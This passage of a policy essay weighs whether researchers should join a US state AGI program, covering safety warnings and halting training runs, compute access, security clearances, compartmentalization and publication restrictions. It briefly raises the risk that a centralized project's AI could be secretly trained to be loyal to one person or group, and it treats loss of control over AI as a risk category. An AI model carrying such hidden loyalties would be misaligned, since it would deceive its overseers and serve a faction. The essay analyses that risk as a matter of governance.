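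A commenter in *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, a discussion of this argument, replied that Shlegeris greatly overestimates the influence and resources such people would have. Shlegeris thinks one more safety-minded person adds much less at Anthropic, which already has many. The case for joining would therefore be weaker if the program had already absorbed Anthropic's staff.

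Joining could also make the danger worse, because safety work inside a lab speeds up AI too, a side effect that troubled Irving. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* goes further, arguing that safety work at the labs is harmful on balance. A commenter there asked whether it would be better if the labs filled the same jobs with less capable or less worried people.

The commenter's point weakens the arguments both for and against joining. If someone else would take the post, a recruit changes the program's safety and speed only by the difference between the two people. But this assumes that a replacement exists. If only a couple of hundred people can manage the largest training runs, a single refusal might slow the program, and many refusals would change who works there.

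### Whether one project would slow down

Companies find it hard to slow down because one that waits can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single government project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI and oppose a national project, accept in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that it might make a halt to American development simpler, because there would be fewer developers to coordinate.

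American labs have some ability to pause. *Beyond our control*, in The Business Times, reports that OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer, and that Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining a new model by at least six weeks. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A state program with no American rival could presumably wait longer.

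Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives several reasons to doubt that a single program would make AI development safer. China might respond by speeding up and centralizing its own work, leaving the American lead no larger. Pausing at the crucial moment could be politically harder if leaders had justified the program as a way to beat China. Teams inside the program could still race one another. Centralizing would also remove some benefits of competition, because companies scrutinize each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

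Amodei wants the government to have the authority to halt any model too powerful to contain easily. Officials can use that authority from outside when a company builds the model, but in a state program the government would have to halt its own model, and the officials involved might have staked their careers on the program's success.

Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures by how much of each kind of risk they carry.

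| Future | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries agree to halt frontier AI | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue under light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Countries deter each other by threatening sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

For a lab researcher considering a move, the useful comparison is between the national project and light regulation, because one person's choice of employer can't bring about a global halt. On these ratings, the project is better at preventing misuse, because dangerous models would spread less, but no better at preventing loss of control. It also carries a higher risk of war and of a lasting bad regime. The ratings are the judgment of two people who dislike the idea of a national project. But they also call light regulation "extremely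 unsafe", so their argument is a reason to leave a frontier lab as well as not to join the state.

### Theft and concentrated power

Aschenbrenner's worry about Chinese spies matters to safety-minded researchers too, because thieves could remove a stolen model's safeguards and a country that expects to lose its lead has less time to be careful. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

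Forethought's researchers agree that a single project's weights would be harder to steal, but they expect China to try harder to steal them, and perhaps sooner. They also see no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies. This seems right to me, so security is a better argument for government help than for a government program. A researcher who cares mostly about theft could press for that help while staying at a lab.

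Forethought worries more about concentration of power, and for that reason its best guess is that centralizing would be "probably net bad". It is very uncertain, though, and thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than whether to centralize. A single project would have no Western competitor and closer ties to the president. Someone could also more easily train the project's AI to be secretly loyal to one person or group, because fewer independent experts would be in a position to find out, and each expert who joined the program would leave one fewer outside it. The project could have checks on its power, but its leaders could abandon them later.

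Barnett and Scher are not convinced that separate companies would spread power much better than a single project. They expect AI to bring massive economic inequality even with several developers, and they point out that someone could still try to seize power through methods such as extortion. Their doubts weaken the case for separate companies, but they do not show that a single project would be safer.

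### Lending a name, losing a voice

Well-known safety researchers would bring a program credibility as well as skill. In 1945 the American government set up the Interim Committee to advise the president on nuclear energy, and a panel of four physicists advised the committee. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that the panel was meant partly to appease scientists who feared an arms race and American first use of the bomb. The physicists were not full members, and the committee did not have to follow their advice. Many of their colleagues disagreed with the panel about bombing Japan, and some said so in a report led by James Franck and in Szilárd's petition.

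She proposes giving technical experts full votes on a board whose decisions bind the project. This answers the objection only for the experts on the board, because a famous researcher in an ordinary post would lend the program their name without getting a vote.

Secrecy could also stop staff from warning the public. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic protested that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be at fault, according to The Hill. Classification is a stronger barrier than a company's agreement because revealing classified information can be a crime. The signers of the 2026 letter could explain their reasons publicly under their own names, which Rotblat could not do when he left Los Alamos.

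Staff might instead raise concerns inside the program. Several agencies already have "dissent channels" through which employees can object to a policy. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using them, and that the government's Office of Special Counsel calls the legal protection for those who use them "untested". Contractors' employees have some protection when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger is hard to prove for AI because experts disagree widely about how likely and how close it is.

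### One recruit's expected effect

Some invented probabilities show how these arguments combine. Suppose a researcher is considering a post that someone else will otherwise fill. Joining reduces the chance of a catastrophe by roughly

p × a × (c₁ − c₀) − h × (d₁ − d₀) − o

- p is the chance that the program begins a training run that will end in catastrophe unless someone stops it. Let it be 10 percent.
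- a is the chance that the leaders would stop the run if someone warned them. Let it be 20 percent.
- c is the chance that the person in the post gives a warning that nobody else would have given. Let it be 1 percent for the researcher (c₁) and 0.3 percent for the replacement (c₀).
- d is the number of days by which the person's work brings AGI forward. Let it be 3 for the researcher (d₁) and 2 for the replacement (d₀).
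- h is the extra chance of catastrophe from each day of hurry. Let it be 50 in a million.
- o is how much the researcher would reduce the risk in his or her next-best job. Let it be 40 in a million.

Joining reduces the risk by 50 in a million overall. The better chance of a warning reduces it by 140 in a million, but the extra hurry adds 50 and the lost work elsewhere adds 40. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes.

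| Change | Reduction in risk from joining (per million) |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| The leaders would heed a warning 10 percent of the time | −20 |
| The replacement would be just as alert | −90 |
| The post would otherwise stay empty | 10 |
| The leaders would heed a warning 80 percent of the time | 470 |

The answer reverses if the chance that the leaders would heed a warning falls below about 13 percent, or if the replacement is nearly as alert as the researcher. If the researcher thinks AI is more dangerous and doubles p to 20 percent, the benefit of joining rises from 50 to 190 in a million, because a warning could prevent more harm. But if the leaders would never listen, joining increases the risk however large p is. Two researchers who are equally afraid of AI can therefore reach opposite decisions if they disagree about whether the leaders would listen.

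The calculation leaves out the credibility a recruit lends the program and the recruit's lost freedom to warn the public. If these together were worth more than 50 in a million, they would reverse the result too. Nobody can estimate c to within a factor of ten, so the formula is more useful for working out what to ask about a program than for deciding whether to join it.

For people who reason this way, even a tiny change in the probability of catastrophe can outweigh a large salary. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, reducing its probability by 50 in a million would save 400,000 lives on average, and a researcher who believed that joining would do this might regard a pay cut of several million dollars as minor. If the same researcher believed that joining would increase the probability by 90 in a million, that would mean 720,000 more deaths on average, and no realistic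 salary would persuade them to join. Concern for safety could therefore be one of a program's strongest draws or one of its strongest deterrents, depending largely on whether researchers trust its leaders to stop.

### Conditions for joining

A program's design can change the chance that a warning works far more than a single recruit can change anything else in the formula. Barnett and Scher oppose a national project, Forethought leans against a single one and Hastings-Woodhouse takes no side, but their conditions for a safer program fit together fairly well. Joining would be much easier to defend if a program met these:

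- **Staff can halt a training run.** Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff stop a run through one designated contact. The person would justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams, perhaps within an hour, and longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can stop production. She accepts that someone could use the power for sabotage, and suggests as an alternative that staff could request a pause and get a quick review.
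- **A board outside the chain of command can refuse permission.** Civilian technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would vote before each major stage, such as training a model or using it inside the project. Going ahead would take a supermajority and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she thinks pauses are likely to be necessary. A program whose schedule left no room for them would fail this condition.
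- **Dissent gets an answer.** A panel from outside the dissenter's chain of command would have to resolve each complaint, a representative could speak for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous, and the dissenter could appeal. Contractors' staff would have the same rights as government employees. The law would protect anyone with a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.
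- **Leaders admit that the project might have to stop.** Barnett and Scher want leaders to acknowledge the risk explicitly, and want a plan that would let them notice in time that their approach was too dangerous. They present most of this as open research questions. One of the hardest is how to get people to abandon a project when doing so may mean giving up power.
- **The program's power has limits.** Forethought suggests that a project might only train and safety-test models, then share models close to its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. It could also bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media. Its researchers had seen no plan that they thought nearly robust enough.
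- **Staff can leave, and can tell overseers why.** Aschenbrenner expected researchers in his project to have less freedom to leave. Without this right, the other conditions are worth less, because staff could not respond if leaders broke them.

Candidates could check some of these conditions before joining. Laws are public, and the membership of a board that Congress creates usually is too, but candidates have no reliable way to tell whether leaders mean what they say about stopping. Legal guarantees should therefore count for more than assurances in an interview. Candidates would have more bargaining power before joining than after, especially if several of them insisted on the same terms.

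Protection for staff who dissent may be the easiest of these conditions to get. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection for AI staff could win the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. He thinks such majorities would be much harder to find for strong rules on AI development, and President Trump opposes any binding rules. A program that began before Trump's term ends in January 2029 might therefore protect staff who raised an alarm but not require anyone to act on it.

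## Access to computing power

A state program's computing power might attract any researcher, whatever their opinion of the state. Training and testing AI models takes large numbers of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the number available to researchers limits how many experiments they can run and how large each one can be.

An experiment that uses eight chips for five days takes 40 chip-days. A researcher with four chips can do that much computing about 36 times a year, and one with 100 chips about 900 times. Scale is the harder limit, since a training run that needs 10,000 chips for a month would take the researcher with four chips about 200 years. Small experiments cannot always replace such a run, because a technique that works on a small model can fail on a large one.

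### Compute per researcher

One way to compare employers is compute per researcher, the chips available for research divided by the people who share them:

compute per researcher = C × S / N

- C is the number of chips the employer has.
- S is the share of them it sets aside for research, since labs also need chips to serve customers.
- N is the number of researchers.

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that a typical academic AI researcher in 2024 could use about four GPUs at a time, and that 85 percent had no budget for renting more from cloud companies. These figures are rough because they come from a survey, in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), that reached only 50 researchers at 35 institutions through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack. The GPUs also varied, with popular models costing from $1,300 to $19,000 each.

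Labs do not publish equivalent numbers, so the rows below for the lab and the state program combine real machines with invented figures for staff and for the share of chips used in research. The lab has 200,000 chips, the number xAI gave for its Colossus cluster in 2025, and sets aside half for research. The state program has 400 researchers and uses El Capitan, the Energy Department's supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, which has about 44,000 chips.

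| Employer | Chips for research | Researchers | Chips per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | | | 4 |
| Frontier lab | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| State program with all of El Capitan | 44,000 | 400 | 110 |
| State program with a quarter of El Capitan | 11,000 | 400 | 28 |

So a small program could match a lab's average with far fewer chips. The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because El Capitan exists mainly to simulate nuclear weapons and the weapons scientists would want to keep it.

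The average also doesn't show the size of the largest possible run, which matters a great deal to people who build frontier models. The lab in the example could put 100,000 chips into one model, and the state program could put in 44,000 at most. Researchers who want to train the most capable model in the world would look at this total rather than the average, which is more relevant to those who want to try many small ideas. During a big run, an AGI program might have few chips left for researchers' own ideas.

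### Who would come for it

Many academics have moved to companies that have more compute, but it is hard to tell how many moved for that reason. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the 42,000 AI researchers whose pay and publications Dinlersoz and Goldschlag tracked. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Researchers began leaving universities faster around 2017, when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced. Young researchers drove the increase and went mostly to large firms at least 20 years old.

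Akcigit and colleagues call the firms that AI researchers leave academia to join "compute-rich" and think universities cannot match their infrastructure. The study's data cover publications, patents, employers and earnings, but not compute. Researchers who left academia earned 63 percent more than similar people who changed jobs within it, so pay could explain much of the movement.

Georgetown's CSET surveyed researchers for its report *The Main Resource is the Human*. The peer-reviewed version, *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), reports 410 complete and 123 partial responses, nearly all from the summer of 2022. Two thirds of those who finished the survey worked in academia. Respondents rated how important different factors were to the success of their most significant recent project. Ninety percent called talent very or extremely important, 52 percent said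 the same of large amounts of compute, and 51 percent of unique data. If their budget doubled, about half said they would hire people first, and about a fifth would buy compute first.

Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race* reports that 35 percent of surveyed academics named better computing resources as a significant reason to move to industry, and 70 percent named better pay. A state program would offer better computing resources, which fewer academics named, rather than better pay.

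These results probably understate the draw for the people an AGI program would want. Gelles and colleagues found that heavy users of compute worried most about running short, and were more likely to count compute as an important reason to leave academia. Academics who used the most compute were the most worried group. They accept that compute constrains progress on large general-purpose models, but say this affects a small minority of AI researchers. An AGI program would recruit from that minority. The survey also ended months before ChatGPT appeared, and its response rate was probably below 2 percent, since the researchers had collected about 31,000 addresses.

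In AIhub's interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Veronica Kinoshita and Rebecca Gelles explained the general lack of concern by saying that academics without much compute had already chosen fields and projects that did not need it. An offer of 100 chips would mean little to someone who has built a career around using four. It might mean more to a doctoral student who has yet to choose a subject, though the student would need training before running a frontier model.

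Access to computing power should be a weaker draw for frontier-lab staff, who already have the chips. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), a survey of natural language processing researchers, found that 6.6 percent of respondents had access to 85.6 percent of the GPUs. Respondents at large companies were slightly less likely than others to say that more compute would make their work more valuable. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that some industry teams have no more computing power than academics do. But in the 2023 survey, respondents at small companies reported the least trouble running experiments, even though they had few GPUs.

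A state program might attract safety researchers who lack computing power at their labs if it guaranteed them a fixed share of its machines and they believed the guarantee. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI smarter than people. The company had promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured at that point, but when Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". He also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, and he went to Anthropic, another frontier lab.

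### Public and private clusters

Governments would struggle to offer more compute than the labs do now. The table gives approximate chip counts from the owners' announcements up to the end of 2025.

| Machine | Owner | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, with British government funding | 5,400 |
| JUPITER | European Union and Germany | 24,000 |
| Frontier | US Energy Department | 38,000 |
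| El Capitan | US Energy Department | 44,000 |
| Aurora | US Energy Department | 64,000 |
| Colossus | xAI | 200,000 |
| Project Rainier | Amazon, for Anthropic | nearly 500,000 |

The counts are a rough guide because the chips differ in speed, and each Amazon chip is weaker than Nvidia's best. Private clusters have also grown since the counts were made. At the launch of the Genesis Mission, an American official said the national laboratories had the world's top three supercomputers, according to Newswav's *Trump orders moonshot-like Genesis Mission*. That ranking includes only machines whose owners submit results, and AI companies mostly do not submit their largest clusters.

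The Energy Department must also share its machines among many people. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) puts the number of scientists, engineers and other specialists involved at about 40,000. If Frontier, El Capitan and Aurora were divided equally among them, each person would get fewer than four chips, about what an academic has. An AGI program would need new machines or would have to take existing ones from other scientists. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is adding two new systems, Discovery and Lux, and in October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory.

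Companies have pledged $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to a White House fact sheet of 8 October 2026. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists the eleven companies. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. The other six promised $50 million or $100 million each. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* reports that the pledges consist of credits and software tools, with no cash, and that the fact sheet does not specify the period they cover, how they will be divided among agencies or how the companies valued them.

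If a chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $2.4 billion would rent about 110,000 chips for a year, or 37,000 for three years. These are upper limits because part of the $2.4 billion is the value of software. More than 15 agencies will share the total for work on energy, health, space and other fields, so an AGI program could not count on much of it.

The Genesis Mission may weaken the draw of computing power. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that research teams from 342 institutions will get access to advanced models and high-performance computing while keeping their current jobs. Demand was strong, though applicants also wanted the grant money. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* reports that the Energy Department chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Academics who can get public compute at their own university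 have less reason to join a state program for it. They would still lack the means to train a frontier model, which access to finished models does not provide.

A government computing cluster also loses its appeal quickly. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* notes that the compute used to train notable models has been doubling about every five months. If that continued through a recruit's three-year term, the compute used in the largest training runs would grow about 150-fold. Faster chips and longer runs would account for part of that growth, but a state that bought one big cluster and then stopped buying would soon fall behind. Five respondents to CSET's survey doubted that government compute would stay accessible, well supported and up to date.

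### Closing the private alternative

A state could also make its compute more attractive by restricting everyone else's. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a US president could do this through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to accept national defense contracts and control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. The president could reserve most of the country's advanced chips and data centers for a state program, which would in effect ban private frontier training runs without nationalizing any company. A literal reading of the Act seems to permit this, she writes, but whether it would work is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

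The "DX Rating" in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal is based on the same law but is much milder, because it only gives the program's orders priority. To control the general market in chips, the president would first have to find that chips were scarce and critical, and that defense needs could not otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the government could take over a lab's machines but could not use this power to order its researchers to work on them.

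It might not need to. Making the lab job worse raises V in the joining condition, just as improving the state job does. A lab that could not train new models would also probably pay less. If lab pay in the earlier example fell from $2 million a year to $500,000, the V that the researcher with $0.5 million saved would need in order to join would drop from 1.65 to 0.47.

Taking computing power away from private labs is closer to compulsion than the other draws are. A researcher who joins for better machines while the lab job remains open is better off by his or her own judgment. One who joins because the state has taken the lab's machines may be worse off than before, and prefers the state program only to the options that remain. Those options would include retiring, changing fields or moving to a lab abroad, so the pressure falls short of conscription. It would be weakest on wealthy researchers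 and on foreigners with good offers at home.

A government might restrict private training runs for reasons unrelated to recruitment. After 1946, American law made fissile material a government monopoly, mainly to control the bomb, but this also meant that physicists who wanted to work on reactors had to do so on the government's terms. Some safety-minded researchers might welcome a limit on private training runs, though they would have less reason to if the state's own program were exempt.

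### Secret data and unsolved problems

Governments hold some data that companies cannot buy, and this advantage doesn't depend on restricting anyone. The Department of Veterans Affairs plans to use the Energy Department's supercomputers to train models on health records and genetic data from its Million Veteran Program, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. Another project will use AI to design and test nuclear weapons components faster. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, and only people with clearances can see the detailed results.

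Access to data might attract ordinary researchers more than access to chips would. Gelles and colleagues found that researchers rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. In CSET's earlier survey, respondents also commonly cited unique resources as a reason to take Pentagon work.

It is less clear that the government's data and problems would attract people who want to build AGI. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports 33 national challenges, and those it describes mostly apply AI to other subjects, such as space data and biology. Physicists and biologists may find them very appealing, but for researchers who most want to make AI itself more capable, the most interesting work is already at the frontier labs. Military planning or intelligence analysis might offer problems that no lab has, but candidates would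 have to take the value of secret problems and data on trust, whereas they can test a public cluster before accepting a job.

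## Secrecy, publication bans and security clearance

A secret program has to investigate candidates before it can show them its problems and data. Once they join, secrecy affects their travel, friendships, daily work and publications.

### Investigation and waiting

American intelligence agencies begin the clearance process only after making a conditional job offer, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*. Candidates fill in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, which covers close foreign contacts and foreign trips over the previous seven years. Investigators check credit records, confirm past jobs and addresses, and interview friends, neighbors and colleagues. Officials then judge the results against criteria that include loyalty, foreign influence, debt, drug use and psychological condition. The process takes 9 to 12 months on average, and already having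 a clearance may not shorten it.

A former senior intelligence official calls the CIA's clearance process "uniquely intimidating, intrusive and exhausting" in Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, and warns interested students to expect this. Researchers in a contractor-run lab or a company under state orders would probably go through the industry process instead. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, publishes the latest average processing times.

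| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Adjudication (deciding on the evidence) | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

These averages are not comparable with older figures, which covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases. On that older measure, a Top Secret clearance took 205 days across the government, against an official goal of 114 (Performance Accountability Council, *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)*). Investigations for the most sensitive posts have fallen from 157 days to 60 (Performance Accountability Council, *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q3)*). The agency that runs most of these investigations says AI is cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). But adjudication now takes longer than investigation,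 so faster checks alone would still leave candidates waiting for months.

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of workers can start after a preliminary check, before the final vetting decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. The estimate covers everyone the government vets, including many in jobs far less sensitive than AGI research. A recruit who started early might have to do unclassified work until the clearance came through.

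While candidates wait for clearance, they stay at their current lab, which can offer them new shares or a better project. If 5 percent of them changed their minds each month, only about two thirds would be left after eight months, so a program with 400 posts would need about 600 people to accept its offer. With a two-month wait, it would need about 440.

### Citizenship

A presidential order normally limits clearances to American citizens. An agency can give a foreign expert access to particular secrets for a particular project, through what the rules for contractors call a Limited Access Authorization. But the expert can see only what the government would be willing to release to the expert's own country, and contractors' foreign staff cannot see Top Secret or nuclear weapons information. A Chinese citizen could therefore see almost nothing of an American program intended to compete with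 China.

Nobody seems to have published the share of frontier-lab researchers who are not citizens, but several figures suggest it is large.

- International students earned nearly 60 percent of AI-related PhDs at American universities in the last decade, according to the National Security Policy Center (2026).
- Among leading researchers at American institutions in 2019, 31 percent had taken their first degree in the United States, 27 percent in China, and 11 percent each in India and Europe. These figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, and cover authors of papers accepted at NeurIPS.
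- Six of the eight authors of the paper that introduced the transformer were born abroad, writes Kraus (2025), in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*.
- A senior researcher at a leading lab told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of frontier-lab researchers were foreign-born, and that a fairly high share of lab employees were Chinese nationals. This is one person's impression.

Many researchers who were born or educated abroad have lived in the United States long enough to become citizens, and naturalized Americans can hold clearances. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers who had studied in China and were working at American institutions in 2019, and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025.

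The citizenship rule matters most for scarce skills. Suppose only 200 people can manage the largest training runs and the program needs 60 of them, or 30 percent. If 30 percent of the 200 are not citizens, the program has to persuade 60 of the remaining 140, or 43 percent.

Citizens with family abroad may face more suspicion. Former defense and intelligence officers told Harris and Harris that Chinese intelligence targets people of Chinese descent, including American citizens, and pressures them through relatives in China. If this is right, investigators have a reason to examine these candidates closely even though they have done nothing wrong. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42 percent already felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Heavy screening for family ties could put off good candidates who are eligible.

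Harris and Harris want the government to expand Limited Access Authorizations aggressively and to build a separate clearance process for the project, which would run checks in candidates' native languages and use commercial data that ordinary investigators do not. The president could loosen the citizenship rule by issuing a new order, but it would be harder to investigate someone's life in a country whose government will not cooperate.

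### The polygraph

Some agencies also require a polygraph, which records signs of stress such as changes in breathing and sweating while an examiner asks about crime, drugs and spying. In 2003 the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, concluded that the test was not accurate enough for screening employees. In its hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, including ten spies, a test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, while a test lenient enough to fail only about 40 innocent people would miss eight of the spies.

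At the strict setting, a polygraph would wrongly fail about 64 of a program's 400 loyal researchers. Researchers who understand base rates may find this especially hard to accept. After a spying scare in 1999, Congress ordered polygraphs for thousands of staff at the nuclear weapons laboratories. Many scientists there objected, though they already held clearances, and the Energy Department scaled back the tests in 2006.

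### Contacts, travel and the site

Cleared staff have to report close relationships with foreigners and any foreign roommate who stays for more than 30 days. They also normally need approval for private trips abroad, including, for a naturalized citizen with parents in India, a visit home to see them. Barnett and Scher consider a duty to report foreign travel as a possible "light-touch" way to protect algorithmic secrets. That duty may well seem light compared with the rest of the clearance process, but it would burden researchers with friends and family in several countries more than it does most government employees.

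The government also investigates people after they are hired. It has largely replaced checks every few years with continuous vetting, in which computers search records for signs of trouble and alert security staff. According to ClearanceJobs, company representatives told officials that an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new program, and that nobody can say how long the alert will take to clear.

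Working at a secure site might be the largest change to researchers' daily lives. Staff cannot bring phones or even fitness trackers into secure rooms, and they cannot take work home. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* quotes the policy researcher Dean Ball, who thinks top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. A secure site in San Francisco or New York would avoid that problem but would probably be harder to guard.

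Isolation also cuts researchers off from outside software. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris in early 2025 that AI already wrote as much as half of their lab's code, and the share has grown since. A program would need coding assistants inside its sealed network as good as those recruits used before joining.

### Compartments and the colloquium

Compartmentalization limits how much a spy or a careless employee can reveal, but it also separates researchers from most of their colleagues. A program of 400 people has 79,800 pairs who could talk about their work. Dividing them into ten sealed groups of 40 leaves 7,800 pairs, about a tenth. If the secrets are spread evenly across the groups, a spy in one group learns about a tenth of them.

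Harris and Harris show why secrecy in AI research has both large benefits and large drawbacks. Lab researchers generally told them that some single algorithmic insights could let an adversary train frontier models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. Sharing the same insight with a colleague in another compartment could save that colleague months of work.

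General Groves wanted each person on the Manhattan Project to know only what the job required, and most of the project worked that way. AI Frontiers describes Los Alamos as working that way too, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium where scientific staff from every division heard about its main problems. Groves regarded this as a security risk. Los Alamos was fairly open internally, though it was fenced, its mail was censored and travel was limited.

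The physicist Richard Feynman later told two stories about the harm compartmentalization did. At Los Alamos, young soldiers with technical training ran the calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for, and solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they began inventing better methods and working at night, and solved nine problems in the next three months. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium, staff did not know enough about the bomb to store the material safely. They risked causing a nuclear chain reaction until a visiting physicist noticed and Feynman went to explain the danger.

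These are one man's recollections, and other things may have changed for the soldiers at the same time. Still, the first story suggests that secrecy can weaken a mission's appeal to people who have already joined.

Openness also carried a security risk. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British group, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Compartments might not have prevented this, because Fuchs worked on the bomb's implosion design himself, but they would have kept him from learning about the rest of the work.

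A program that let its researchers discuss their work freely with each other, as Oppenheimer did at Los Alamos, would have to trust all of them, so it might vet more strictly and turn away more foreigners. One that relied on compartments could admit people it trusted less, but the work would be slower and duller. Nobody has measured how much compartments slow AI research.

### Keeping out a foreign intelligence service

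Protecting an AGI program against China's best spies would be harder than protecting an ordinary secret project. A RAND report summarized by AI Frontiers sets out five levels of security for AI models, the highest meant to withstand state operations with more than 1,000 staff. Such operations could last for years and involve hacking, tampering with equipment and recruiting insiders.

Such a program would keep model weights on computers with no outside connection, in guarded buildings. Two authorized people might have to approve any risky action, as at the National Security Agency after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets in 2013. Harris and Harris propose adding detailed questions about relatives' whereabouts and past travel, monitoring of staff communications, and inspection of personal phones and laptops. They admit this would slow research and frustrate researchers, and want the government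 to help pay for tools that make secure work more convenient.

How many people would have to live like this is disputed. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly on frontier models, because most lab work does not require direct access to the weights. This seems right if the weights are the main secret. But if a ten-minute conversation can give away an algorithm worth billions of dollars, the program would have to watch anyone who knows such an algorithm, which could be most of its senior researchers. Recruits would therefore want to know whether the program would protect its algorithms as closely as its weights.

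### What the law can keep secret

Ordinary classification covers information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. Under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify such information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, but they may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. A lab's own discovery does not become classified just because it is dangerous, but officials can classify the same discovery if the lab's researchers make it under a state contract.

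Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen working from public sources. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article by Howard Morland, who had no security clearance, on how the hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the law was constitutional.

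Congress has passed no law requiring secrecy for AI research at private labs and universities. If it did, staying out of the state program would no longer protect researchers' freedom to publish. The law would probably also drive some of them abroad.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order inventors to keep their patent applications secret, even when they had no public funding. Each order lasts a year and can be renewed, and violating one can lead to up to two years in prison. The Act matters less to AI labs, which keep many of their best methods as trade secrets instead of applying for patents.

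Prepublication review is the rule a recruit would notice most. People with access to the most sensitive secrets sign an agreement to submit writing on related subjects to the government before publishing it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but the Supreme Court still made him give up his earnings from it. A researcher therefore cannot avoid review by leaving the secrets out of a paper, and the duty continues after the job ends.

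### The cryptographers' settlement

Academic cryptographers once negotiated milder restrictions on publication. In the mid-1970s, university researchers began publishing strong encryption methods. Until then, the National Security Agency (NSA) had largely had the field to itself. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that discussing such work at an international meeting might break arms export law. Stanford's lawyers advised two of Martin Hellman's students not to present their papers, so Hellman presented them himself. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a University of Wisconsin professor, but withdrew it after protests.

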